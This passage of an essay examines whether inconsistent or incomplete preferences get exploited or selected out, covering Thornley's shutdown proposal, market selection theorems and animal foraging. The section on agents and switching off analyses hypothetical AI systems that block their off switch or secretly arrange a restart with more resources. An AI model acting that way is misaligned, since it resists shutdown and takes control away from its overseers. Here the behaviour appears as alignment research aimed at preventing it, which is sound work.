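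Wentworth replies that looking ahead isn't enough, because real agents rarely know which trades they will be offered. Thornley answers that the agent can treat an uncertain offer as a lottery. In an example adapted from one of his, an agent cares about music and exercise. A violin scores 10 for music and 0 for exercise, a canoe scores 0 for music and 10 for exercise, and adding a coin to the violin raises its music score by 1. The agent gives exercise a weight somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, gives music the rest, and prefers one plan to another only if the first scores higher at both ends of this range. If the agent takes the canoe, it has a one-in-two chance of being offered the violin with the coin.

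| Plan | Score with exercise at 0.4 | Score with exercise at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the violin | 6 | 4 |
| Take the canoe and keep it | 4 | 6 |
| Take the canoe, then A-plus if possible | 5.3 | 5.2 |

No plan beats another in both columns, so the agent may follow any of them. A commenter objects that keeping the violin is a mistake, because the third plan gives the agent either A-plus, which is better than the violin, or the canoe, which is no worse.

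Thornley replies that the commenter's principle would make preferences cyclic. If a ticket pays the violin plus a coin on heads and the canoe less a coin on tails, the principle implies that the ticket is better than the violin and worse than the canoe, which would make the canoe better than the violin. If a second ticket pays the canoe plus a coin on heads and the violin less a coin on tails, the principle implies that it is better than the canoe and worse than the violin, which would make the violin better than the canoe.

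Thornley is right about the principle, but the table shows a smaller problem. If the agent tosses a coin between keeping the violin and settling for the canoe, it scores 5 on average in both columns, which is worse than the third plan under either weighting. Choosing at random between acceptable plans can therefore be worse, by the agent's own preferences, than choosing one of them outright. The agent can avoid this by treating each random choice as a plan and comparing it with the others.

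An agent that remembers what it has turned down and looks ahead in this way can't be exploited through the gaps in its preferences. If an agent doesn't remember, its losses may still be tolerable. If traders make four such offers a year and it accepts each with probability one half, it loses about one coin a year, so keeping a record is worthwhile only if the record costs less than that.

### Agents that let people switch them off

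Thornley wants AI systems to have gaps in their preferences because he thinks this could stop them from resisting shutdown. Suppose a system can complete 10 tasks by noon and 20 by evening, and there is a 50% chance that people will switch it off at noon. It could reduce that chance to 10% by blocking the off switch, which takes as long as one task. The expected number of tasks is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 if it leaves the switch alone and 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 19 = 18 if it blocks it, so a system that maximises this number blocks the switch.

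With complete preferences, the system is neutral about shutdown only if it values the short day and the long day exactly the same. One extra task in the long day would give it a reason to resist shutdown, and one extra task in the short day a reason to seek it.

In Thornley's 2025 version of the proposal, the system has preferences only between courses of events of the same length. It prefers 10 tasks to 9 if the day ends at noon, and 20 to 19 if the day ends in the evening, but it has no preference between a short day and a long one. Blocking the switch makes the result worse for each length, so the system doesn't block it. With some further conditions, Thornley derives that the system will maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It can still work hard, because it prefers 20 tasks to 19 on a long day. But it won't give up a task to prevent a power failure that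 would also end its day, unless its owners make an exception.

The main objection is that the gap may not stop the system from interfering with the switch. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, one commenter imagines a system that picks a plan in which people press the switch, or one in which they don't, and then makes sure it succeeds. Petersen agrees that the choice rule alone doesn't prevent this, and relies on the other conditions in Thornley's proposal to do so. Those conditions seem to help, because a system that ignores the probability of each length has no reason to give anything up to bring about either result.

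Another commenter builds on the A-plus example to raise a harder case, in which a system lets people switch it off after secretly arranging to restart later with more resources. Petersen replies that the rule still lets the agent in that example end up with either B or A-plus. But the rule also requires the agent to give up A, so it can make an agent cross a gap when something better is available on the other side. In Thornley's version, a day with a secret restart would presumably count as one long day. The system could then prefer it to an uninterrupted long day with fewer resources, and the gap would not prevent the secret restart.

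The gap also may not last. Thornley conceded in his original 2023 proposal that the usual reason for agents to protect their goals may not apply to gaps. If the system came to prefer long days to short ones, it would start choosing long days, and its current preferences give it no reason to object to that. He considered training systems to value keeping their preferences as they are, but said he wouldn't want to rely on it. Further training could therefore close the gap even if nobody had ever exploited the system.

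## Do competitive markets drive out traders who do not maximise expected utility?

Financial markets are a good place to examine the prediction that exploitable agents lose their resources, because economists can specify exactly how wealth passes from one trader to another. Economists made a similar prediction in the 1950s, in response to critics who objected that managers have neither the information nor the tools to maximise profits. Armen Alchian, Stephen Enke and Milton Friedman replied that managers don't need them. They argued that firms that happen to behave like profit maximisers prosper and expand while the others run out of money, so economists can treat the survivors as if they had calculated how to maximise profits.

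Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, survey later work on this idea. They coined the name "market selection hypothesis" for the claim that markets move wealth towards rational decision-makers. They also report Tjalling Koopmans's early complaint that anyone who believes in selection should model the selection itself, not the maximisation it supposedly produces. A model that Dutta and Radner published in 1999 supports his point. In it, firms that maximise their expected discounted dividends almost surely fail in finite time, while some other rules give a firm a chance of lasting forever. If new firms are varied enough, nearly all the firms left after a long time are ones that did not maximise profits.

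### Two investors and a coin

Blume and Easley's simplest example has two possible outcomes in each period, such as heads and tails of a fair coin. Traders can buy one security that pays 1 unit if the coin lands heads and another that pays 1 unit if it lands tails. Two investors have logarithmic utility, which means that doubling their wealth is worth the same to them however rich they are. Both spend the same fraction of their wealth each period and invest the rest. An investor with logarithmic utility splits her investment in proportion to the probabilities she assigns, so if she gives heads a probability of 0.6, she puts 60% into the heads security.

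Suppose an investor with wealth w gave probability b to the outcome that then occurred, and the security for that outcome cost q. Her wealth in the next period is

w′ = βbw / q

where β is the fraction of wealth she invests. Both investors have the same β and pay the same price, so both terms cancel in the ratio of their wealth:

w₂′ / w₁′ = (b₂ / b₁) × (w₂ / w₁)

The first investor correctly gives heads a probability of 0.5, and the second gives it 0.6. Each has 100 units to invest. In this market, the price of a security is the average of the investors' probabilities, weighted by their wealth, so heads costs 0.55 and tails costs 0.45.

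| Result of the toss | First investor receives | Second investor receives | Ratio of second to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 50 / 0.55 = 90.9 | 60 / 0.55 = 109.1 | 1.2 |
| Tails | 50 / 0.45 = 111.1 | 40 / 0.45 = 88.9 | 0.8 |

One head and one tail together multiply the ratio by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. In logarithms, the second investor's expected loss relative to the first is

0.5 ln(1.2) + 0.5 ln(0.8) ≈ −0.020

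per toss. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the ratio has fallen to about 0.13, and the second investor owns 11.5% of their combined wealth. Luck can hide this for a while. The second investor is ahead after 100 tosses if at least 56 of them land heads, which has a probability of about 14%. After 1,000 tosses, the probability that he is ahead is below 0.1%.

The average ratio never falls, since 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1. A few very lucky histories, in which the second investor owns nearly everything, balance the many in which he is nearly broke. Which trader survives depends on the expected logarithm of wealth, which describes the typical history.

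Neither investor violates any of the axioms. The second believes the wrong odds, but his preferences are consistent and his probabilities add up to 1, so nobody can money-pump him or make a Dutch book against him. Here the market has moved wealth from one expected-utility maximiser to another.

### What the selection theorems require

Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley in 2006 for a wider class of economies, proved that this pattern holds well beyond logarithmic utility. If some traders have correct beliefs, only traders whose beliefs become correct survive in the long run. The proofs require complete markets, where traders can bet on every event that matters, and a total amount to consume that stays between fixed limits above zero. Traders must also discount the future at the same rate and maximise expected utility, added up period by period. Their attitudes to risk can differ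 without affecting who survives.

Because of the last condition, the theorems compare expected-utility maximisers only with each other, so they can't show that such traders drive out traders who don't maximise expected utility. Blume and Easley also prove that a trader can satisfy the axioms with any series of forecasts, as long as each is a proper probability distribution. Survival in these theorems depends on how accurate the forecasts are, and the axioms don't require accuracy.

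If discount factors differ, a trader's prospects depend on what Blume and Easley call the survival index:

s = ln β − Σ p ln(p / b)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, p is the true probability of each, and b is the probability the trader gives it. This sum, called the Kullback-Leibler distance, measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. It is 0.020 for the second investor above. A trader whose index is below someone else's vanishes. Suppose the first investor saves 95% of her wealth each period. If the second saves more than about 97%, his higher saving rate outweighs his mistaken beliefs. At 98% he would typically be almost three times as rich as she is after 100 tosses, and market prices would eventually settle at his wrong odds.

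An investor can also pay too much for accuracy. If learning the true odds took 3% of the first investor's wealth every period, she would fall behind the second, whose mistake costs him only 2%. Blume and Easley cite a 2005 model by Emanuela Sciubba in which informed traders pay for their information and the uninformed don't vanish. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) reaches a related result using replicator dynamics, in which more successful types of trader become more common. In that model, whether boundedly rational traders persist depends on how the two types affect each other's returns and on the difference in the frictions they face. Blume and Easley are sceptical of applying replicator dynamics to markets. They consider it at best a simple special case, which might describe imitation under unlikely assumptions about what traders can observe, and suspect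 that economists choose it mainly because game theorists have long used it.

If a coin is fair, but one trader gives heads a probability of 0.4 and another gives it 0.6, both are equally wrong and both survive. Each owns almost all the wealth at some times and almost none at others, so the price of the heads security keeps swinging between 0.4 and 0.6 and never settles at 0.5.

The theorems can fail when markets are incomplete. Blume and Easley construct a case in which two traders can save only by buying one asset, which doubles their money every period. One trader, the realist, knows this, while the other, the optimist, always expects it to triple. Given their preferences, the realist saves a quarter of his wealth each period and the optimist saves three-eighths, so the optimist's wealth grows relative to the realist's by a factor of 3/2 per period. If they start with equal wealth, the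 realist has 2.5% of their combined wealth after nine periods. He would end up with the larger share if he could bet on the return, but no security lets him do that. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but the mechanism is plausible enough, since a person who overrates his investments may well save more.

Unlimited economic growth is another exception. Suppose the economy grows by 2% per period, the correct investor has a relative risk aversion of 2, and the investor who gives heads a probability of 0.6 has one of 0.5. In the version of the survival index that Blume and Easley derive for growing economies, the second investor gains the difference in risk aversion times the growth rate, or 1.5 × 0.02 = 0.03 per period. He loses only 0.020 through his incorrect beliefs, so he takes over the market. He is more willing to put off consumption until the economy is richer, and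 would have the same advantage if there were no risk.

### Betting rules that win without being rational

Blume and Easley's earlier work, from 1992, modelled each trader as a rule for how much to save and how to divide those savings among assets, without assuming that the rule came from preferences. Among rules that save equally, market selection favours the one whose share of wealth has the highest expected logarithmic growth. For repeated bets at fixed odds, this is the Kelly rule, which an investor with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs also follows. Expected-utility maximisers with other utilities use other rules, and they can lose out to traders who are not rational.

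In an invented example, a coin lands heads with a probability of 0.6, and a bookmaker pays 2 units for every unit bet on the correct side. Four investors split all their wealth between heads and tails on every toss. Three maximise expected utility. The fourth puts 62% on heads when the bookmaker lists heads first and 58% when he lists tails first, and each order comes up half the time. The fourth investor is inconsistent because the order of the list doesn't affect the coin.

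| Investor | Share bet on heads | Average growth per toss | Typical growth per toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct beliefs, logarithmic utility | 60% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Influenced by the order of the list | 58% or 62% | 4.0% | 1.9% |
| Correct beliefs, square-root utility | 69% | 7.7% | 0.1% |
| Logarithmic utility, thinks heads has a probability of 0.9 | 90% | 16.0% | −25.3% |

After 100 tosses, the inconsistent investor is typically about six times as rich as the one with square-root utility, whose preferences are consistent and whose beliefs are correct. Her inconsistency costs her almost nothing unless someone exploits it. A bookmaker could do so by repeatedly changing the list of bets and charging her to rearrange hers each time. If his charges exceeded her advantage of about 1.8% per toss, she would fall behind the other investor.

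(The theorems of Sandroni and of Blume and Easley don't apply here, because the investors never choose how much to save and the bookmaker's odds never respond to their bets.)

The last row resembles an argument for the survival of "noise traders", who trade on worthless information. De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann argued in 1991 that overconfident traders take more risk and so earn higher average returns. Most would do badly, but a lucky few would gain wealth fast enough to keep the group's share of the market rising. Blume and Easley reply that this takes two limits in the wrong order, letting the number of investors go to infinity before time does. With infinitely many overconfident investors betting on separate coins, some would always be lucky enough to keep the average up, but in any finite group everyone's luck eventually runs out and the group is left with almost nothing. Real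 markets have finitely many investors, so this reply seems to defeat the argument, though a large group could take a long time to fail.

### Learners who do not know the odds

Real traders have to learn the odds, and how they learn affects their survival. An expected-utility maximiser learns by Bayes's rule, starting with a probability for each hypothesis and revising it as evidence comes in. Computer scientists often use a learner that assumes nothing about how outcomes arise. It adjusts its investments according to what has paid off, to keep its regret low. Regret is the gap between what the learner earned and what the best fixed rule in some class would have earned on the same sequence of outcomes.

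*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) studies competition between the two kinds of learner. A trader's regret is the amount by which the logarithm of its wealth falls short of what the best constant division of its investment would have produced. Since every trader has the same benchmark, the difference between two traders' regrets gives the logarithm of their wealth ratio. A trader therefore survives if and only if its regret stays at most a constant above every competitor's.

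If a Bayesian's finite list of hypotheses includes the truth, the Bayesian's regret stays bounded on average. The low-regret learners' regret usually grows like the logarithm of time, and even this slow growth is enough to ruin them. If it grows as half the logarithm, the learner's wealth relative to the Bayesian's shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T periods. After 10,000 periods, this ratio has fallen to about a hundredth of its initial value.

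But the Bayesian does badly if his list of hypotheses leaves out the truth. Suppose the coin is fair and his list contains only 0.55 and 0.6 for the probability of heads. He becomes increasingly certain of 0.55, which is closer to the truth, and his wealth falls by an average of about 0.5% per toss relative to that of someone who knows the coin is fair. After 10,000 tosses, he has less than a billionth of a billionth of that person's wealth, and the low-regret learner has easily overtaken him. Easley and colleagues prove that any low-regret learner drives out a Bayesian whose list lacks the truth, however small the error. They get the same result for a Bayesian who considers the right hypotheses but makes tiny random mistakes in weighing new evidence against old.

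A Bayesian who considers every possible probability of heads cannot leave out the true one, but he learns more slowly. Blume and Easley show that among Bayesians who all learn the truth eventually, those who have to estimate more quantities vanish in competition with those who estimate fewer. Considering every probability is a disadvantage against a trader whose shorter list includes the true one, but an advantage when nobody else's list does. Both kinds of Bayesian maximise expected utility, yet a low-regret learner, which Easley and colleagues regard as boundedly rational, can beat either kind if it learns faster.

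### Preferences about when uncertainty ends

In the standard theory, a single number determines both how much a trader dislikes risk and how much she dislikes variation in her consumption over time. Recursive preferences separate the two. Traders with such preferences still satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms for gambles within a single period, but they may care about when they learn the result of a gamble, even if the possible results and their probabilities stay the same. They therefore don't maximise the expected sum of discounted utilities.

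Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, finds that when traders have recursive preferences, those with less accurate beliefs can survive alongside those with more accurate beliefs, or even dominate them. In his model, markets are complete and there are two types of trader with identical preferences. Total income grows at a random rate, and the two types disagree about the average rate and never revise their beliefs.

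An optimist about growth holds more of the risky asset. QuantEcon's lecture *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* separates three effects on his wealth. He earns a premium for the extra risk. He loses some growth because his wealth fluctuates more, as the overconfident gambler above does. He also changes how much he saves, because he expects a higher return. With standard preferences, these effects combine so that only the accuracy of beliefs matters. A very risk-averse trader with standard preferences is also reluctant to postpone consumption, so if he expects high returns, he feels rich and spends more now, which offsets the premium. With recursive preferences, he can be just as risk-averse without spending more.

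The simplest case is one in which expected returns don't affect saving at all, which happens when a measure of the willingness to postpone consumption, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, equals 1. Let γ be relative risk aversion, σ the volatility of growth, and g the amount by which the optimist overestimates growth, while the other type is correct. For γ above 1, QuantEcon's formulas then reduce to two conditions:

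the optimist survives if g < 2γ(γ − 1)σ²

the correct trader survives if g > (γ − 1)σ² / (1 − 1/(2γ))

With a risk aversion of 5 and a volatility of 2% a year, the first limit is 1.6 percentage points and the second about 0.18.

| Optimist overestimates yearly growth by | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | The optimist takes over |
| 1 percentage point | Both survive |
| 2 percentage points | The correct trader takes over |

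A slightly optimistic trader drives out a trader with correct beliefs because he collects the risk premium without taking extreme risks. If his error is one percentage point, he can't drive the correct trader out completely. Once he owns nearly everything, he has bid up the risky asset so far that it returns less than the safe one, and the correct trader recovers by selling it short. If his error is two percentage points, he takes so much risk that he is driven out himself.

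More generally, both types can survive only if risk aversion exceeds the inverse of the elasticity, which also means that traders prefer to learn the results of gambles early. If risk aversion is lower than that, either type may take over, depending on luck. In an earlier version of the paper, Borovička (2011) notes that economists commonly use preferences with the higher risk aversion to explain actual asset prices.

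Both types of trader in the model have the same recursive preferences, so the result doesn't show that traders with those preferences would beat expected-utility maximisers. It does show that we can't rely on the market to correct mistaken beliefs. The result also depends on traders never learning. An optimist who saw a century of lower growth than he expected would presumably revise his beliefs.

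### Ambiguity-averse traders

Several economists have modelled markets in which expected-utility maximisers compete with traders who violate expected utility because they are ambiguity-averse. In an extreme version, Scott Condie's 2008 model, which Blume and Easley summarise, the ambiguity-averse traders hold a set of probability distributions and judge each portfolio by the distribution that is worst for it. If total income is certain, they can survive by holding a riskless portfolio, but then they have no influence on prices. If total income is risky and the true distribution is in their set, they vanish in competition with expected-utility maximisers who know the truth. If they refuse to hold any risk, the other traders collect the premium for bearing it. If they hold some, they act like expected-utility maximisers who believe the worst distribution, and they lose out to traders whose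 beliefs are correct.

In *Survival with ambiguity*, Guerdjikova and Sciubba (2015) get a different result with a milder kind of ambiguity aversion. In the working paper version (Guerdjikova and Sciubba 2012), they object that Condie's test mixes the effect of ambiguity aversion with the effect of knowledge, because only his expected-utility maximisers know the true distribution. They therefore give all traders the same information, correct beliefs and the same discount factor. In the important case, nature draws a new probability distribution for income each period, so nobody can ever learn which one is coming. Traders can buy securities that depend on income, but not on which distribution nature has drawn.

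An ambiguity-averse trader in this model works out her expected future utility under each possible distribution, applies a function φ that makes bad cases count for more, and averages the results. Her total value is

V = u(c) + βφ⁻¹(average of φ(expected future utility under each distribution))

where u(c) is the utility of consumption today. If φ is a straight line, she is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

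Suppose φ is the square root, and her expected future utility is 4 under one distribution and 16 under another, equally likely one. The square roots are 2 and 4, which average 3, and squaring this gives 9, whereas an expected-utility maximiser would calculate 10. The slope of φ, 1/(2√x), determines how much weight she gives to a little extra future utility under each distribution. It is 1/4 under the bad distribution and 1/8 under the good one, so she acts as if the bad one had a probability of 2/3. She effectively has wrong beliefs, which reduce her survival index by at most 0.059.

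But the average of the two slopes is 3/16, which is 1.125 times the slope of 1/6 at 9, so she also acts as if her discount factor were 12.5% higher. She therefore saves more, which adds ln(1.125) ≈ 0.118 to her index. This is more than she loses through her distorted beliefs, so she gains on an expected-utility maximiser who makes no mistakes.

Some other kinds of ambiguity aversion don't have this effect. If φ is the exponential function −e^(−ax), her aversion stays the same however well off she is, and the two slopes are always equal. She then has distorted beliefs but no extra patience, and she vanishes if total income is risky. Guerdjikova and Sciubba prove that ambiguity-averse traders almost surely survive if their ambiguity aversion, −φ″/φ′, falls as utility rises and their prudence towards ambiguity, −φ‴/φ″, is more than twice their aversion. If total income is risky, they also drive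 out the expected-utility maximisers and determine prices in the long run. Prudence is three times aversion for the square root but only equal to it for the exponential.

If total income is certain, or if traders can gradually learn the true distribution, the ambiguity-averse traders survive whichever function they have, but they have no lasting effect on prices.

This is the clearest counterexample to the claim that markets leave only expected-utility maximisers. But the traders win by saving more, so it doesn't quite show that ambiguity aversion itself is an advantage. An expected-utility maximiser with a sufficiently higher discount factor would presumably beat them. Their survival also doesn't make them unexploitable. Elga and Gustafsson's pump works by threatening to reveal a fact and then make an offer, and nobody in this market does that.

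It is also generous to assume that traders have correct beliefs. Massari (2020), in *Ambiguity, Robust Statistics, and Raiffa's Critique*, considers decision-makers who may not have the true model among those they consider. He finds that ambiguity-averse rules, combined with learning from several starting distributions, are more robust to such errors than expected utility with Bayesian learning. Ambiguity aversion can therefore be an advantage in a market where everybody's model is somewhat wrong. These rules can still fail, however, because they inherit some of the fragility of Bayesian learning. In some problems, an ambiguity-averse decision-maker keeps choosing ambiguous options even though options with known risks would give a strictly higher average utility.

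### Orders placed before the price is known

Whether ambiguity aversion shows up in trading depends on how people trade. Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either 1 or −1, and a risk-neutral trader believes that the probability of 1 is between 1/4 and 3/4, so the share's expected value is between −0.5 and 0.5. If she judges each trade by the worst case and the price is 0.2, she neither buys nor sells, because she would expect to lose by buying if the expected value is −0.5 and by selling if it is 0.5. An expected-utility maximiser would stay out only if the price equalled the value he expected.

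*Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022) shows that this difference disappears if traders place limit orders, which state in advance how much to buy or sell at each price. Suppose the price will be −0.2 or 0.2 with equal probability, whatever the share is worth. The trader could stay out and earn nothing, or she could place an order to buy one share if the price is −0.2 and sell one if it is 0.2. If the share is worth 1, she makes 1.2 by buying or loses 0.8 by selling. If it is worth −1, she loses 0.8 by buying or makes 1.2 by selling. She gains 0.2 on average in either case, so she prefers the order even though she judges it by the worst case.

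Their theorem extends this to risk-averse traders and to prices that carry information about the share's value. It covers the usual models of ambiguity aversion, as long as the trader follows expected utility for known risks and never picks an option when another is better in every state. Whatever limit order such a trader places, an expected-utility maximiser with the same attitude to risk and some beliefs could have placed it. If everyone traded by limit order, the market could not select against ambiguity aversion itself, though it could still select against the beliefs that the orders reflect.

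But the trader has to leave the order in place. Once she sees a price of 0.2, selling again looks bad in the worst case, and she may want to cancel. If she cancels at either price, she loses the gain of 0.2. Here a limit order replaces resolute choice, if the broker makes the order hard to withdraw.

### Why competition protects the inconsistent

None of the traders who vanish in these models loses money to a pump. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) offers a reason. It studies a competitive economy in which consumers may have preferences that change over time and mistaken beliefs about their own future behaviour. In equilibrium, no consumer makes a sequence of trades that strictly reduces her endowment (the goods and claims she started with), although a monopolist could have exploited the same consumers.

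Suppose a woman is due 100 units of money on Wednesday. On Monday she would rather receive it on Friday, so that she saves it, but when Wednesday comes, she wants it at once. A bank with no rivals could charge her 5 units on Monday to move the payment to Friday and another 5 on Wednesday to move it back. She would still be paid on Wednesday, but would have only 90 units after the charges.

With many competing banks and no costs of moving money, if one bank charges 5, another can charge 4 and still make a profit, and so on until the fee is zero. She then moves her 100 to Friday and back, and still has 100. In general, everyone in a competitive equilibrium trades at the same prices, so every trade exchanges things of equal market value. A series of such trades can change what a consumer owns, but it can't leave her with less of something valuable and no more of anything else, because that would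 be worth less than what she began with.

This result is much stronger than Etchart's suggestion that free entry would lower the price of each swap in a pump, and it is a problem for the selection argument. Omohundro expected competitors in a market to find an agent's inconsistencies and take its money, but competition among them protects the agent. To run a pump, a trader needs some monopoly power, for instance because he alone knows the agent's preferences or controls the goods it wants.

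Transaction costs weaken this protection. If moving money in either direction costs a bank 1, competition can lower the fee only to 1, so the woman loses 2 by moving her money to Friday and back. The banks make no profit, because the fees only cover their costs. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) find that such losses are plausible only when people misjudge their own future behaviour. The woman would not make the transfer on Monday if she knew she would reverse it on Wednesday, so she loses the 2 only if she wrongly expects to leave it in place.

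The theorem's protection applies to what a consumer owns before she spends it, not to what she has left at the end of the month. The woman in the example spends on Wednesday what she meant to save until Friday. If she keeps doing so, her share of the market's wealth will shrink, even if no bank takes a fee from her. A perfectly consistent person who cares little about the future will lose market share of wealth in the same way.

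## Does natural selection remove inconsistent preferences?

Natural selection works on offspring much as a market works on wealth. An animal that wastes food or time by choosing inconsistently should leave fewer offspring than its rivals, and animals like it should become rarer.

The evidence from living species is mixed. Bateson (2002) cites experiments in which grey jays and honeybees violate transitivity, even when only an animal's usual choices have to be transitive. But in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) found that male fruit flies rank females from different inbred strains consistently and have more offspring as a result. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* lists reports of transitive choice in primates, birds, fish, worms, slime moulds and bees. Because birds and bees appear in both sets of findings,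 consistency seems to depend on the task as well as the species.

Researchers who study how animals should feed have found that some inconsistent choices may be the best ones available.

### A cycle that brings in more food

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, show that an animal that maximises its rate of food gain can choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. According to a University of Bristol statement, they assume that the options available now indicate which ones are likely to be available soon, and that some options take longer to handle than others.

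An invented example shows how this can produce a cycle. A bird eats three kinds of food.

| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Energy per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 4 |

The food grows in patches, and the bird needs 30 minutes to find a new patch. Each patch contains A and B, B and C, or A and C, which are equally common combinations. Patches with B keep refilling for 12 minutes, but a patch with A and C is gone once the bird has eaten one item.

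In a patch with A and B, the bird has time to eat two As, which give it 24 units of energy, or four Bs, which give it 36, so it eats B. In a patch with B and C, it can get 36 units from B or 48 from C, so it eats C. In a patch with A and C, it gets only one item. A contains 4 more units than C but takes 4 minutes longer. The bird spends most of its time searching and gains only 0.8 units per minute over the long run, so saving 4 minutes would gain it only 3.2 units, and it eats A.

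| Rule | Energy from one patch of each kind | Minutes, including searches | Energy per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A, C over B, A over C | 36 + 48 + 12 = 96 | 120 | 0.800 |
| C over B, B over A, C over A | 36 + 48 + 8 = 92 | 116 | 0.793 |

The second rule is the best of the six possible rankings of the three foods, but it brings in less than the cycle. The result depends on how scarce food is. If the bird could find a new patch in 10 minutes, the ranking would bring in 1.64 units per minute and the cycle 1.60. The two rules do equally well when a search takes 22 minutes.

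The bird can also violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change an animal's preference between the options it already had. Suppose the bird occasionally finds a patch with all three foods. B's presence means the patch will last, so the bird eats C, although it would have eaten A if B had been missing. McNamara and colleagues' model also produces violations of this principle.

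In its statement, the University of Bristol applies the idea to a small property developer who buys, renovates and sells one house at a time. He may prefer house B to house A when only those two are for sale, but he can't rule out A if a third house is available, because the houses take different amounts of time to renovate.

### An option worth having but not choosing

An option can affect an animal's choice even if the animal doesn't expect to use it. *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) shows that a second option may serve as insurance against a run of bad luck, and that this can make the best choices cyclic.

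Another invented example, lasting only two days, produces such a cycle. An animal starts well fed, and the same two feeding sites are open on both days. If it finds food on the first day, it can rest safely on the second; otherwise, it must find food on the second day or starve.

| Site | Chance that a predator kills the animal | Chance of finding food if no predator does |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 70% |
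| B | 0% | 50% |
| C | 6% | 100% |

On the second day, a hungry animal goes to whichever open site gives it the better chance of surviving. It has a 66.5% chance at A, 50% at B and 94% at C. We can use these figures to work out where it should go on the first day.

| Sites open | Where it goes if hungry on day two | Chance of surviving both days |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 85.5% starting at A, 83.3% starting at B |
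| B and C | C | 97.0% starting at B, 94.0% starting at C |
| C and A | C | 94.0% starting at C, 93.3% starting at A |

The animal should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. B is safe but often yields nothing. If the other site is C, the animal should try B first, because if it finds nothing it can almost certainly avoid starving by going to C the next day. If the other site is A, a day without food is much more dangerous, so the animal should start at A. Changes in hunger don't explain the cycle, because the animal is equally well fed each time it makes the first choice.

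### Hunger and decoys in starlings

Hunger explains some of the apparent inconsistencies seen in experiments. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) gives the example of a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee right after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Her appetite has changed, so nobody would call her irrational.

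Experimenters can unintentionally change an animal's appetite when they add an option. They can describe the options to a person, but an animal has to try each one many times, so an extra option may change how much it eats during training.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested this on starlings, using options that differed in the amount of food and the delay before it arrived. They paused for 60 seconds between feeding opportunities, and the last column below includes this pause.

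| Option | Units of food | Delay in seconds | Units per minute overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 | 10 | 4.3 |
| Quick | 2 | 4 | 1.9 |
| Slow decoy | 5 | 20 | 3.8 |
| Small decoy | 1 | 4 | 0.9 |

The large and quick options give the same amount of food per second of delay, and each decoy gives half as much. Some psychologists think that people and animals value an option by comparing it with the others available. If so, a decoy could change the preference between the large option and the quick one. But the slow decoy provides much more food than the small one, so a bird trained with the slow decoy is better fed.

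In the first experiment, the researchers used no decoys but gave the birds extra food to imitate the difference in intake that the two decoys would have caused. The birds preferred the large option more strongly when they had received less food (p < 0.01). In the next experiment, two groups of six starlings trained with each decoy in turn, and one group received extra food to make its intake the same with both. In the group without extra food, the preference for the large option was stronger with the small decoy than with the slow one (p = 0.06), and this difference grew during each session. In the group with equal intake, the researchers found no difference (p = 0.68). They also found no effect of including a decoy when intake was the same.

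Each group had only six birds, so a real effect of the decoys could easily have gone unnoticed. The experiment without decoys is more convincing because it shows that food intake alone can shift the birds' preferences in this direction.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that hunger also explains some earlier findings. In one experiment, grey jays chose between one raisin a short way into a tube and three raisins deeper inside, where the jays presumably felt less safe. Jays that had collected about 25 raisins during training were more willing to go deep than jays that had collected about 62. The experimenter attributed the difference to the options each group had seen in training, but the first group may have needed the food more.

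The researchers don't claim that hunger explains every inconsistency. Some seem to come from the nervous system itself. For example, *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces a worm's reversed preferences to its sensory neurons.

Even a real inconsistency may do an animal very little harm. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* reports cycles among the food choices of a monkey that had eaten its fill. A full monkey that picks the wrong piece of fruit loses almost nothing, and selection can hardly act on a mistake that doesn't affect survival or reproduction. The same mistake matters more to a hungry monkey, and as the title indicates, hunger made the monkeys more consistent.

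### Is anything violated?

One objection is that the bird and the two-day animal only look inconsistent because A, B and C are incomplete descriptions of their options. The economist Herbert Gintis raised it in *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (Nature News, 2014), when asked about McNamara and colleagues' result. He said that there are really more than three options, because each option also includes the probabilities that foods will appear or disappear. Huneman and Martens argue more generally, in *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* (2017), that when selection seems to directly favour a violation of the axioms, one can often redescribe the case so that the animal doesn't violate them.

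The bird's time is worth 0.8 units per minute. If we subtract that amount for every minute it spends eating, we can rank all its options on a single scale.

| What the bird gets | Energy | Minutes | Energy minus the value of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Cs | 48 | 12 | 38.4 |
| Four Bs | 36 | 12 | 26.4 |
| Two As | 24 | 12 | 14.4 |
| One A | 12 | 6 | 7.2 |
| One C | 8 | 2 | 6.4 |

In every patch, the bird chooses whichever of its options is higher on this list, so its preferences are transitive. The animal with two feeding sites always picks the plan with the best chance of survival, so it maximises expected utility, with survival valued at 1 and death at 0.

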